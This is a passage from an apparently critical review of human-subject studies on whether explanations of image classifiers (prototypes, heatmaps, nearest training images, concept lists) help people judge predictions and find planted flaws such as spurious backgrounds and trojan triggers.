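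A more likely problem is that people and the models assess similarity differently. Participants rated the similarity of the two patches in each pair on a four-point scale. For ProtoTree, their ratings correlated at only 0.06 with the model's similarity scores. For ProtoPNet, the researchers compared the ratings with the model's ranking of the pairs, so a negative correlation would apparently mean agreement. The correlations were −0.25 in the distinction task and −0.52 in the agreement task. Neither was significant, but the reported p-values are consistent with a comparison of just ten ranks, which is too few to detect even a fairly strong relationship. The evidence of a mismatch is therefore much stronger for ProtoTree than for ProtoPNet.

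Participants used the prototypes as intended, looking for the bird whose parts matched. With ProtoPNet, they gave prototypes an average similarity rating of 2.9 for classes they judged correct and about 2 for classes they rejected. However, parts that looked similar to participants did not necessarily get a high similarity score from the model.

Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili (2023), in *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers*, criticised *HIVE* for covering only two prototype models and one dataset, and for using rating scales that people could interpret differently. The rectangles *HIVE* showed around prototypes could include parts of the photograph that the model had not responded to. *HIVE* also hid the scores and grouped the prototypes by class, which departed from how such models reach a decision.

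In their own experiments on Mechanical Turk, they tested six prototype models and one method that extracts concepts without classifying, using images of birds, cars, and a few groups of cats, dogs and related animals. They divided interpretability into three questions.

Participants judged whether each prototype showed a relevant part of the subject. They accepted 95.2 per cent of the prototypes from TesNet, the best model, 89.6 per cent from ProtoTree, 65.5 per cent from ProtoPNet and 51.8 per cent from SPARROW, the worst.

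No model did well when participants judged whether the matching region showed the same thing as the prototype. They accepted 43.0 per cent of TesNet's matches, 40.4 per cent of ProtoPNet's and 35.0 per cent of ProtoTree's. These results support Kim and colleagues' finding of a mismatch, and they come from a study that asked a simpler question and tested more models.

Participants tried to guess a model's answer from the ten prototypes that a photograph activated most, shown with their relative scores and a number identifying each class. They were right 96.0 per cent of the time for ProtoPNet and at least 85 per cent for three other models, but only 48.8 per cent for ProtoPool, which shares prototypes among classes.

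The high scores on the third question are consistent with the poor *HIVE* results, because participants could answer it without looking at the pictures, by counting how often each class number appeared and noting which had the highest scores. The researchers had also kept only photographs for which the top ten prototypes were enough to reproduce the model's answer, which was true of just 12 per cent of ProtoPool's decisions on birds. The test shows whether people can follow the final addition, but they can't tell from that addition whether the answer is correct.

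Davoodi and colleagues also suggest a reason for the mismatch in similarity. A prototype model is trained to separate classes, so a patch has to be closer to the right class's prototype than to any other, but it doesn't have to be very similar to it. With only seven prototypes for seven classes, TesNet reached about 88 per cent accuracy even though the prototypes looked very little like the regions they matched.

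Another guessing task shows how much results depend on the classes. In *Towards Human-Interpretable Prototypes for Visual Assessment of Image Classification Models* (2023), Sinhamahapatra, Heidemann and colleagues showed 15 people only the prototypes and asked which of ten everyday classes, such as ambulance or grand piano, these belonged to. Random guessing would be right 10 per cent of the time. People were right 98 per cent of the time with ProtoPNet and 55 per cent with ProtoTree, whose early branches serve many classes at once. ProtoPNet's prototypes often included most of the object, which made a snowmobile, for example, easy to recognise. Even so, participants unanimously voted only 27 per cent of ProtoPNet's prototypes and 20 per cent of ProtoTree's useful for identifying the class.

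### Showing whole training images

If people cannot follow a model's comparison of small patches, they may do better with whole photographs. Kim and colleagues tested this by adding three example images of the predicted class to the Grad-CAM and BagNet heatmaps, with new groups of 50 people. The gap between right and wrong predictions widened in all four comparisons. On birds, it grew from 5.2 to 20.0 points with Grad-CAM and from 18.0 to 28.0 with BagNet. On ImageNet, it grew from 15.6 to 22.0 with Grad-CAM and from 1.6 to 20.0 with BagNet.

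Participants improved mostly by accepting more of the right predictions, and they still accepted 55 to 63 per cent of the wrong ones. No group saw the examples without a heatmap, so the examples may have helped just as much on their own.

In 2021, Nguyen and colleagues tested heatmaps and examples separately, with 320 lay participants and 11 machine-learning experts. Unlike Kim and colleagues, they showed the predicted label and the model's confidence, and asked whether the label was correct. Before each question, everyone also saw a short definition of the label and three typical photographs of it. One group saw nothing else. Three groups each saw a different heatmap: Grad-CAM, extremal perturbation, or a map of the most conspicuous object, made without using the classifier. A fifth group saw the photograph's nearest neighbours, the three training images of the predicted class that were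 most similar to it according to the network.

The model classified a third of the photographs correctly and made ordinary errors on another third. The remaining third were adversarial, meaning that the researchers had altered them almost invisibly to cause an error. The table shows lay participants' accuracy on this mixture.

| Shown in addition to the label and confidence | Everyday ImageNet classes | Dog breeds |
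|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal perturbation | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Map of the most conspicuous object | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three nearest training images | 76.1% | 57.2% |

Random answers would be right half the time, but a person who rejected every label would score about 67 per cent, since two thirds of the labels were wrong. Every group scored lower than that on dog breeds.

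On everyday classes, people who saw the nearest images did significantly better than those who saw Grad-CAM. People did not do significantly better with any heatmap than with the map that did not use the classifier. On dog breeds, people who saw either the nearest images or extremal perturbation heatmaps did significantly worse than those who saw only the label and confidence.

The researchers also estimated how people would do in ordinary use by leaving out the adversarial photographs and weighting the rest by how often each kind occurs. They compared this with the model working alone, accepting any label above a fixed confidence. On everyday classes, this rule was right 80.8 per cent of the time. People who saw only the label and confidence were right 84.8 per cent of the time, and those who also saw heatmaps were right up to 88.8 per cent of the time. The group with the map that ignored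 the classifier also improved, so the heatmaps may have helped by pointing to the object rather than by explaining the model.

For dog breeds, the rule scored 81.1 per cent and all the heatmap groups scored lower. In this sense, heatmaps hurt the combination of person and model. But people without heatmaps also scored below the rule, so much of the loss came from letting people who knew little about dogs overrule the classifier.

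People shown the nearest images scored 82.9 per cent on ordinary dog photographs, the best result of any group, but did badly on the mixture. Accepting the model's labels more readily could explain both results. The nearest images always come from the predicted breed, so when the model mistakes one breed for a very similar one, the images show an almost identical dog and make the wrong label look right. Accepting more labels helps when most are correct, as in ordinary use, but not when the photographs are adversarial.

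On everyday classes, the nearest images seem to have helped people tell right labels from wrong ones, and not only encouraged them to accept labels. Accuracy was about four points higher with the images than with just the label and confidence, both on ordinary photographs, where most labels were right, and on adversarial ones, where all were wrong. In one example, the classifier labels a bee-eater as a lorikeet. The three lorikeets shown with it have a bright blue and orange pattern that the bee-eater lacks, so the mistake is easy to see.

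The experts also did better with nearest images (six people, right 76.7 per cent of the time) than with Grad-CAM (five people, 68.0 per cent). This is weak evidence that either kind of explanation helped them, because there were so few experts and no group of them saw only the label and confidence.

### Prototype studies from 2025 and 2026

Newer prototype methods often come with a small user study, and several reuse earlier tasks. In *EPIC*, Borycki, Trędowicz and colleagues (2025) repeated the agreement task with 60 people for each dataset. EPIC adds prototypes to an ordinary classifier without changing its predictions. It separates the network's channels so that each responds to fewer things, then shows the training images that activate the most influential channels.

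On ImageNet, participants accepted 63.7 per cent of the right predictions and 55.3 per cent of the wrong ones, a gap of 8.4 points. On birds, they accepted 61.1 per cent of the right ones and 70.6 per cent of the wrong ones, a gap of −9.5 points, so they would have done better by reversing their answers. Acceptance of right predictions, which the paper presents as a success, is of little use if people accept wrong ones even more often. InfoDisent, a related method in the same comparison, did better, with gaps of 15.5 points on ImageNet and 23.4 on birds.

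In a second task, participants saw prototypes for the model's top two classes and chose the one it had predicted, so guessing would be right half the time. With EPIC, they were right 56.8 per cent of the time on ImageNet and 55.0 per cent on birds. Bird results for other methods, several of them from earlier studies, ranged from 51.5 per cent for ProtoPNet to 67.9 per cent for LucidPPN. Participants using ProtoPNet did no better than guessing when choosing between the two most likely species. Participants in the 2023 studies had identified its answers or classes almost perfectly, but those studies supplied class numbers and scores, or used classes as different as a mosque and a toaster.

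A year later, the same group reported a higher figure for a method that uses synthetic prototypes from an image generator instead of training photographs. In *ProDG*, Borycki, Trędowicz and colleagues (2026) found that people chose the right one of two explanations 73 per cent of the time on ImageNet, and less often on birds. The paper compares this with EPIC's 57 per cent, but the tasks differ. The alternative explanation in the new study came from randomly selected classes, which are much easier to rule out than the model's second choice. The reported p-value also suggests that the result is based on only about 60 to 70 answers.

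A larger study gives better evidence that people can learn to see what a prototype stands for. *DisParQ* (Pardyl, Gairola and colleagues, 2026) describes each image with at most 16 learned parts and assigns every location to exactly one of them. In the study, 120 people saw prototypes from this method and two others, on birds, cars and a broader set of objects, and chose which of four regions in a new image each prototype corresponded to. They were right 69 per cent of the time with DisParQ, 60 per cent with PIP-Net and 53 per cent with CFM, compared with 25 per cent expected by guessing.

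This addresses the mismatch in similarity directly, because participants had to identify the same matching region as the model, but they did not judge any predictions. A model can locate the beak in every photograph and still name the wrong bird, and seeing that it located the beak may make a person more inclined to trust its prediction.

*Principal Prototype Analysis on Manifold for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) did compare 25 people who saw prototypes with 25 who saw no explanation, although it studied the controller of a simulated racing car, not a classifier of photographs. The prototypes were typical driving situations that the controller used to choose its actions. The study included situations unlike those in the controller's training. The prototypes helped people anticipate when the controller would fail, without making them more confident overall.

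## Finding planted flaws in a model

People who can judge single predictions may still miss a defect that affects the whole model. For example, a classifier that recognises wolves by the snow behind them labels most wolves correctly, and fails only when a wolf stands on grass or a husky stands in snow. Researchers test whether visualisations expose such defects by planting one in a model, showing people the model's outputs with or without visualisations, and asking whether they would trust or deploy the model. Some trials with clinicians also use deliberately biased models, but they mainly measure the clinicians' own decisions.

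Ratings of how willing people are to deploy a model have no chance level, so they mean little without comparisons. If a visualisation helps people recognise a flawed model, they should rate that model lower with the visualisation than without it. They should also rate it lower than a sound model shown with the same kind of visualisation, because a visualisation that makes people distrust every model does not help them identify the flawed one.

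### Snow behind the wolves

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), the paper that introduced LIME, describes the best-known example of a planted flaw. LIME divides a photograph into segments, hides different combinations of them and records how the classifier's output changes. It then fits a linear model to the results and displays the segments with the largest weights.

The researchers trained a classifier on 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, it classified the animal as a wolf whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom of the picture, regardless of what the animal looked like.

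The participants were 27 graduate students who had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. They first saw ten photographs with the classifier's answers and no explanations. The classifier was right on eight and wrong on two, a wolf without snow and a husky with snow. The students said whether they trusted the classifier to work well in the real world, why, and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then saw the same ten photographs with LIME explanations and answered the same questions. Three evaluators read the answers and decided by majority whether each student had mentioned snow or the background.

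| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or the background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

At least 13 students mentioned the background only after seeing the explanations, which is too many to be chance. But every student saw the photographs first without explanations and then with them, so the explanations may not account for the whole change. By the second round, the students had spent longer with the photographs, and hearing the same questions again may have suggested that they had missed something. A second group that looked at the photographs twice without explanations would have shown the effect of a second look alone.

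Students who looked closely could also have spotted the flaw from the photographs alone, since both mistakes were consistent with a reliance on snow. Twelve students mentioned snow before seeing the explanations, although all of them suggested other patterns too. The explanations may therefore have helped mostly by narrowing down their suspicions. Afterwards, 25 students mentioned snow and 3 still trusted the classifier, so at least one must have done both.

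Colin and colleagues later based a prediction task with separate control groups on this bias, an experiment that also appears in the thesis *Sparks of Explainability* (2025).

### A dog classifier for sale

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, asked 54 people to imagine they were quality testers at a company selling animal classifiers. They recruited them through a university mailing list, and more than 80 per cent had some experience with machine learning. For each model, participants saw photographs of dogs with the predicted breeds and heatmaps, then rated whether the model was ready to be sold, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"), and gave a reason.

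The study had five model conditions. The first was a classifier of ten dog breeds with no planted flaw. In the second, the researchers reset the classifier's last layer to random values, and in the third, they trained it on random labels. The fourth applied the first classifier to breeds it had not been trained on. The fifth used a classifier trained on photographs with a spurious correlation between breed and background. Each breed always appeared against its own background, such as a canyon for beagles and snow for Great Pyrenees. Participants saw this model's predictions on photographs with the same backgrounds.

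Participants rejected the second, third and fourth models, mostly because the predicted breeds were wrong. The model trained on random labels, for example, received median ratings of 1 or 2. Adebayo and colleagues therefore concluded that people rely mainly on predicted labels rather than heatmaps. They added that this may be specific to dogs, because many people know the breeds and might behave differently on an unfamiliar task.

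The conclusion fits the background model less well. That model's labels were presumably right, since the photographs had the backgrounds it had learned. Most participants complained that the heatmap did not highlight the part of the image they expected. The table gives the mean ratings, with medians in brackets.

| Heatmap | Sound model | Model relying on backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 3.88 (4) | 2.35 (2) |
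| SmoothGrad | 3.77 (4) | 1.98 (2) |
| Integrated gradients | 2.81 (3) | 3.05 (3) |

With the plain gradient or SmoothGrad, people rated the flawed model more than a point and a half below the sound one, but with integrated gradients they rated the flawed model slightly higher. The study had no condition without heatmaps, so the odd-looking backgrounds alone might have made people suspicious. But the backgrounds cannot explain why ratings of the same flawed model differed by about a point between SmoothGrad and integrated gradients. Some heatmaps evidently helped people question this model, though ratings varied widely and some participants still recommended it.

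### Checking that a model has the flaw

A planted artefact does not guarantee a flawed model, because the network may learn to ignore it. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) introduced a check called the spurious score in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They used three tasks: estimating a child's stage of development from a hand X-ray, grading arthritis from a knee X-ray, and recognising dog breeds. In each, they added an artefact (a small text tag, vertical stripes or a blurred background) to the training images of one class only.

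The spurious score for artefact $c$ and its class $j$ is

$$\text{score}(c, j) = P\big(f(x \oplus c) = j \;\big|\; f(x) \neq j\big)$$

Here $x$ is an image without the artefact, $x \oplus c$ is the same image with the artefact added, and $f$ gives the model's predicted class. Suppose the tag appeared only on X-rays of children before puberty. The researchers take X-rays that the model places in other age groups, add the tag and count how many predictions switch to "pre-puberty". If 90 of 100 switch, the score is 0.90.

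They called a model spurious if its score was above 0.85 for one of the artefacts, and normal if its score was below 0.1 for all three artefacts and every class. The wide gap between the thresholds makes the right answer clear, since a spurious model's output nearly always follows the artefact and a normal model's hardly ever does. But because of this gap, we can learn little from the experiments about models that rely on an artefact only some of the time, which may be more common outside the laboratory.

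### Informed and blinded participants

The 2022 study also addressed a disagreement in earlier research. Several papers had presented explanations that exposed a spurious correlation, but users in experiments often missed such flaws. Adebayo and colleagues suspected that the successes came from cases where the researchers already knew, or had guessed, what to look for.

The researchers recruited 200 people, of whom 51 were machine-learning researchers or practitioners, 50 had major familiarity with the subject, 47 had limited familiarity and 52 had none. They told a randomly chosen half about possible spurious signals and did not tell the other half. Participants rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a dog classifier for deployment.

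The study compared three kinds of explanation with a control condition that showed only predictions. SmoothGrad supplied heatmaps, TCAV scored how strongly a class depends on named concepts, and influence functions ranked the training images by how much each one affects the model's error on the image being explained. The table shows median ratings, but the paper's significance tests compared the mean rating for each explanation with that of the control. An asterisk marks a result that the paper reports as statistically significant.

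| Explanation | Sound model, blinded | Sound model, informed | Flawed model, blinded | Flawed model, informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4* | 4* | 3* | 3 |
| TCAV | 4* | 3 | 3* | 2* |
| Influential training images | 3* | 3 | 3* | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that no method was effective for blinded participants, because no group conclusively rejected the flawed model. Only informed participants given TCAV reached a median of 2.

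Explanations did somewhat affect the blinded participants' ratings, however. The flawed model's median rating was 4 without explanations and 3 with each kind of explanation, and all three differences in means were significant. A company that released only models rated 4 or higher would have released the flawed model based on the control group's median, but not based on the other groups' medians. Still, 3 is the middle of the scale, so a tester who gives it has expressed doubt without saying that anything is wrong.

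The ratings of the sound model help to show whether participants doubted the flawed model in particular or were sceptical of both. Blinded participants who saw influential training images gave both models a 3, so these explanations apparently made them more cautious without helping them to tell the models apart. With SmoothGrad and TCAV, blinded participants at least ranked the models correctly, giving the sound one a 4 and the flawed one a 3.

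A one-point difference between medians is still weak evidence. Informed participants without explanations gave the flawed model a median rating of 4 and the sound model a 3, so the predictions and chance alone can produce a gap of that size in the wrong direction. Medians on a five-point scale can also shift by a whole point when only a few people change their answers.

The results are also mixed on whether a warning helps. The median rating of the flawed model was lower with a warning only among TCAV users, at 2 instead of 3. It stayed at 3 for users of SmoothGrad and influential images, and at 4 for the control group. TCAV users who were warned also rated the sound model a point lower, so the warning may have made them more suspicious of both models.

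Ratings cannot show whether people found the artefact or merely thought the explanation looked strange. The husky and wolf study is more informative because students had to describe how the classifier worked. Those students were also blinded, and 25 of the 27 mentioned the snow or the background, so people can sometimes notice a flaw they have not been told about. But the snow covered a large area and was visible in the photographs they saw, and two revealing mistakes drew attention to it.

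### When the artefact is missing from the image

A heatmap can highlight only what is in the picture. If a model relies on hospital tags but a tester looks only at X-rays without them, the heatmaps will mark bones and joints, as they would for a sound model. To find the flaw, the tester needs a heatmap of a tagged X-ray for the class that the tag predicts. In the example above, a heatmap for "pre-puberty" could reveal the tag, but one for another age group might not.

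TCAV can also test for hospital tags only if an analyst thinks of them first. The 2022 study compared scores for ordinary concepts, such as parts of the hand, and detected no difference between flawed and sound models. Influence functions reveal the tag only if the analyst starts from a tagged image and notices that the top-ranked training images have tags too. The top-ranked images also come mostly from the predicted class, which can make the flawed model look unusually consistent.

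The seriousness of this problem depends on where the test images come from. Tags will turn up often in more images from the same hospital, but there may be none in images from elsewhere, even though the model could still be given tagged images once a hospital starts using it.

A heatmap can also mislead by highlighting an artefact that is in the image but that the model does not use. Adebayo and colleagues tested this by comparing real heatmaps of tagged images with an ideal map that marks only the tag. They measured the likeness with the structural similarity index, on which 1 means identical. As a rule of thumb, they treated 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate, and anything above 0.75 as high. For a sound model, the similarity should be low, because the tag has almost no effect on its predictions.

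| Heatmap | Hand X-rays, flawed model | Hand X-rays, sound model | Dogs, flawed model | Dogs, sound model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

On the hand X-rays, the flawed model's heatmaps were closer to the ideal map, but the sound model's also resembled it moderately. On the dog images, the two models were almost indistinguishable, and the sound model scored higher with the plain gradient. A tester who saw such a heatmap could easily conclude, wrongly, that a sound model relied on the tag. The sharp edges of printed text may be partly responsible, because some heatmaps resemble the output of an edge detector.

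Participants rated dog classifiers. For dogs, SmoothGrad's scores were only 0.76 for the flawed model and 0.73 for the sound one. If SmoothGrad's images for the two models were similar, participants who failed to reject the flawed model may have had little evidence against it.

The blurred background was harder still to find. Even when the model was flawed and the image was blurred, the heatmap's similarity to the ideal map was only 0.13 to 0.35. Knowing about the blur in advance would not help much if the heatmap does not mark it.

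### Information that people may not see

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied to these findings without testing people. They asked whether explanations contain any information about a flaw, even if a person could not see it. To measure this, they trained a second classifier to decide from an explanation whether it came from a flawed model or a sound one.

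For each artefact, the researchers trained 100 flawed models and 100 sound ones from different starting values. A second classifier learned from the explanations of 70 models of each kind, then judged whether explanations of new images from the remaining 60 models came from a flawed or a sound model. Its accuracy is the Explainer Divergence Score, and guessing would give 0.5.

The idea comes from information theory. A perfectly trained classifier's average error, measured in bits, would be

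$$\ell \approx 1 - D_{JS}(P_{\text{flawed}}, P_{\text{sound}})$$

where $D_{JS}$ is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the explanations that the two kinds of model produce. It is 0 if the explanations are indistinguishable and 1 if they never overlap. Real classifiers are rarely good enough for this error to be a reliable estimate, so the paper reports accuracy instead.

The images were simple computer-generated shapes, and the artefacts were a small square, a stripe and random noise. On flat shapes, the classifier identified flawed models from heatmaps 72 to 83 per cent of the time, depending on the artefact. On three-dimensional shapes, it was right at least 98 per cent of the time. It was right 68 to 89 per cent of the time across the two datasets when using influential training images, and 57 to 74 per cent when using a method that extracts concepts.

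Surprisingly, accuracy with heatmaps of the three-dimensional shapes was at least 98 per cent even for images that had no artefact and belonged to an unrelated class. Cardozo and colleagues could see nothing in these heatmaps that would have alerted a person. A planted flaw apparently changes how a network processes all sorts of images, so explanations of artefact-free images can carry traces of the flaw, but the traces do not show what the flaw is.

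The paper presents this as evidence about unknown flaws, but the second classifier learned from explanations of 70 models with the same flaw it later had to detect. A person testing one unfamiliar model has no such collection to compare it with. The experiment shows that these artificial images contain the information, not that anyone could use it to discover a new kind of flaw. The researchers also did not measure what people can perceive, so their statement that the information is often invisible to people is based on their own inspection.

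Cardozo and colleagues also question the similarity index in the 2022 study. In a toy example, they replaced heatmaps that marked the artefact perfectly with pure noise. The index fell only from 1.000 to 0.965, while the accuracy of their classifier fell from 82 to 51 per cent. In the 2022 study, however, two images of random noise had a similarity close to zero. The index must depend heavily on the kind of images and how researchers prepare them, so its absolute values deserve less weight than comparisons within one dataset.

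### Planted triggers and synthetic images

Methods that build images from scratch can get around the missing artefact because they do not need a photograph that contains the flaw. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) tested whether such images help people find trojans, which are planted rules that make a network give a particular wrong answer whenever a certain trigger appears.

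Researchers planted 12 trojans in an ImageNet classifier by altering a small share of its training data. Four triggers were patches pasted into the photograph, such as a smiley face that made the network answer "bullfrog". Four were styles applied to the whole photograph, such as jaguar fur or wood grain. The last four were everyday objects, such as a fork that made the network answer "cicada". The patches and styles worked on 82 to 100 per cent of test images, and the everyday objects on 31 to 43 per cent.

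The researchers recruited 1,000 people and divided them into ten groups of 100. Nine groups each saw images from one method, and the tenth saw images from all nine. For each trojan, participants used the images to pick the trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5 per cent of the time.

With the best single method, people found the trigger 49 per cent of the time on average, according to the later competition report. This was about four times the chance level, so some synthetic images conveyed useful information. The best methods included two that create patches to fool the network and a third, SNAFUE, that searches for real images with a similar effect. One form of feature visualisation also did fairly well when applied to the output for the wrong answer, but another failed. Visualising ten units inside the network helped less than visualising the output directly, which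 supports the earlier point that knowing what excites a unit reveals little about the model's answers. The group that saw images from all nine methods had the highest average, but the difference was not significant.

People could not identify the style triggers with any method. A style has no outline or location, which may make it hard to show in a patch. The heatmaps similarly failed to mark a blurred background.

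The task was easier in several ways than finding an unknown flaw. Participants were shown the right answer and only had to recognise it. The methods also started from the wrong class that the trojan makes the model predict, whereas a real tester would have to examine all 1,000 classes without knowing which had a problem. Casper and colleagues add that planted triggers tend to create unusually strong associations, which makes them easier to find than naturally occurring flaws.

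They also ran 16 heatmap methods on images that contained a patch trigger and measured how well the maps matched the patch's position. Most methods struggled to beat a simple edge detector, and the heatmaps often missed the patch even though it was clearly visible. This part of the study had no participants, so it doesn't show how people would have read the heatmaps.

*The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) describes a contest based on the same network. One team beat the record of 49 per cent with an improved patch generator. For each patch and everyday object, at least one method from the 2023 study or the contest helped people to find it, but the styles remained hard to find.

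In a harder part of the contest, teams had to name the triggers of four more trojans in the network, which the organisers kept secret, without a list of options. Two of the five entries had all four right (a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant), two had three right, and one had only the spoon. This is the best evidence here that visualisations and related tools can uncover a flaw the user does not already know about. But the teams were specialists who knew that each trojan existed and which wrong answer it produced.

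Both fully successful entries also compared the network with a clean one. One of them, TextCAVs, scored thousands of named concepts and listed those that mattered to the altered network but not to an ordinary ImageNet classifier. Such a comparison removes everything the two networks have in common and leaves a short list of possible flaws. A company testing its only version of a model may have no clean copy to compare it with.

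### Studies from 2025 and 2026

Recent work has also tried to make flaws easier to find by changing what people inspect. Enouen and Galhotra (2025), in *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining*, used classifiers that base every prediction on a list of concepts. Each concept appears as a set of image patches or as a name, depending on the model. Users mark the concepts that the model should not use, such as the beach behind a bird. The researchers then delete these concepts and retrain the model to depend less on them.

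This avoids part of the problem with missing artefacts, because users inspect what the model has learned overall instead of its explanation of one photograph. The procedure improved accuracy by up to 26 per cent over the original model for the group of images on which the model did worst. But the users knew they were looking for spurious concepts. The improvement depends on the retraining method as well as on the users' choices, so it does not measure how well they spotted the flaws.

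Blinded participants did much worse in *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models* (Correll, Havens and Nourani, 2026), which used charts about a simple model rather than pictures of a neural network. The model predicted that Black men would fail the bar exam, the test for becoming a lawyer in the United States, and that everyone else would pass. It was right 93.7 per cent of the time, but predicting that everyone would pass would have been right 94.8 per cent of the time.

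After an attention check, 83 participants remained. Each saw eight candidates with the model's predictions and judged whether each candidate would pass. One group saw little else, a second also saw accuracy statistics, and a third saw those statistics, charts of the candidate's scores and short profiles of similar candidates. All the added information was accurate, but none of it revealed that the model used only race and gender.

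Participants with the most information agreed with the model 82.6 per cent of the time, compared with 69.5 per cent in the other groups. They also trusted it significantly more than the group with the least information. Twelve of the 28 people in that group mentioned a problem with race or gender, and fewer did in the other two groups. Nobody in any group described the model's rule correctly.

The evidence about perceived fairness is weaker. The groups differed significantly only on the question about race, not on those about gender, general bias or ethics. The study by Correll and colleagues shows that accurate but irrelevant charts can make people more willing to follow a flawed model. It cannot show whether a relevant chart would have stopped them, because no group saw an explanation that exposed the rule, such as a chart of how much each attribute mattered.

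## Recognising concepts and using them to find biases

Concept visualisations, like the charts in the bar-exam study, can be accurate without revealing anything about the model's rule. Someone may recognise that a gallery of images shows beaks without learning whether the model relies on beaks, and many studies of concepts test only recognition. To find out whether people learn anything true about a model from a gallery, researchers need to know what the model relies on and check people's answers against it.

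### Matching and naming concepts

Elisha, Barkan and colleagues (2026), in *ConEx*, tested concept recognition with 58 people. In their method, a language model lists visual features of each class, such as a yellow beak for a hornbill, and a second model finds the matching regions in photographs. ConEx then averages the classifier's activations for those regions and subtracts the average for regions that show other concepts, which gives a concept vector similar to TCAV's. The study compared ConEx with ACE, which finds concepts by clustering pieces of images, and with another automatic method, MCD.

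Participants saw a photograph with one concept highlighted and five candidate concepts from the same class, each shown as a set of typical examples. They were asked which candidate matched the highlighted region, and could pick up to three or none. One random choice would be right 20 per cent of the time, but the test has no exact chance level because the number of choices could vary. Participants also said which candidates they recognised and described those in one or two words. The researchers measured how similar the descriptions were using word embeddings, which turn words into lists of numbers.

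| Method | Correct matches | Candidates recognised | Similarity of descriptions, same concept | Similarity of descriptions, different concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConEx | 72.1% | 70.5% | 0.52 | 0.28 |
| ACE | 58.5% | 49.5% | 0.41 | 0.34 |
| MCD | 34.3% | 62.3% | 0.47 | 0.39 |

ConEx did best on every measure, but it had an advantage because its concepts began as short phrases that people could easily think of themselves. People said they recognised MCD's concepts at least as often as ACE's but matched them correctly much less often, which shows that a feeling of recognition can mislead.

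None of these questions was about the classifier. In a further test, people gave ConEx's lists of concepts an average of 8.5 out of 10 for how well they matched their classes. Any sensible list of a hornbill's features would probably score well, whether or not the classifier used them. ConEx also discards concepts that cover too little of the object, so it would probably discard the snow behind a wolf. This makes the remaining concepts easier to recognise but less useful for detecting when a classifier relies on the background.

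In *LLEXICORP*, Kůr, Bajger and colleagues (2025) had a language model write the descriptions. For each of eight ImageNet photographs, their method selects the five channels that contributed most to the classifier's answer. It shows images that strongly activate each channel and a heatmap of where the channel responds in the photograph. The language model describes what the images have in common and explains how that pattern relates to the photograph and the answer.

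The 21 volunteers agreed with 78 per cent of the descriptions of the example images. They agreed only 61 per cent of the time that a description identified the highlighted areas in the photograph, and disagreed 26 per cent of the time. For the most important concept in each photograph, agreement was 94 per cent for the example images and 85 per cent for the highlighted areas. For the other four concepts, it was 70 to 77 per cent and 52 to 58 per cent respectively. As with the sparse-autoencoder features for branches and water, the volunteers found it easier to say what the example images showed than to find the same thing in a new photograph.

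One of the paper's examples shows why agreement with an explanation is weak evidence that it is true. A channel's example images contained wooden sticks lying side by side, and in a photograph of a cheeseburger its heatmap covered the French fries. The language model wrote that fries resemble sticks and often accompany cheeseburgers, which supported the classifier's answer. The explanation is plausible, but the study did not test whether removing the fries would make "cheeseburger" less likely. Volunteers called the explanations useful for understanding the prediction 65 per cent of the time, but they had no way to check whether a plausible explanation was correct.

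### How many concepts people can handle

Some explanations list every concept that counts for or against a class. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, studied explanations that approximate a classifier's output with a weighted sum:

$$s_j = \sum_k w_{jk}\, c_k$$

Here $s_j$ is the score for class $j$, $c_k$ is 1 if concept $k$ is in the photograph and 0 otherwise, and $w_{jk}$ is the weight of that concept for that class. In one example, a bed adds 4.2 to the score for "bedroom" and a sofa subtracts 1.3. The explanation predicts the class with the highest score.

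The researchers recruited 125 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, and each person judged ten photographs of places. Most were given a list of 8, 16 or 32 concepts and ticked the ones they could see, while the interface updated the scores of four classes. They then chose the class they thought the model had predicted, so random guessing would be right 25 per cent of the time. Another group saw ten example images for each class instead of concepts.

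| Explanation | Concepts in the photograph that people recognised | Model's answer predicted correctly | Median time per photograph |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 64.8% | 17.4 seconds |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 63.2% | 27.5 seconds |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 63.6% | 46.2 seconds |
| Example images | not applicable | 60.0% | 11.6 seconds |

For the concept groups, the third column shows how often the participant's ticks gave the highest score to the class the model chose. The researchers used only photographs for which the correct ticks would produce the model's answer, so perfect recognition would have scored 100 per cent. Participants' mistakes in spotting concepts therefore made more than a third of the predictions wrong, even though the interface did the arithmetic. The lead of about five points over example images could easily be chance, since each group had only about 30 people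 and their scores varied widely.

Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend using no more than 32 concepts, far fewer than the 112 to 1,197 that existing methods used. They based this limit mainly on participants' preferences. When participants saw how accurately explanations with 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64 concepts reproduced the model's answers, 82 per cent chose 8, 16 or 32, and only 6 per cent chose 64. The recognition test shows no sharp limit at 32. Recognition fell most between 8 and 16 concepts, the test included nothing above 32, and prediction accuracy hardly changed. A developer looking for a fault might accept a longer list than a lay person.

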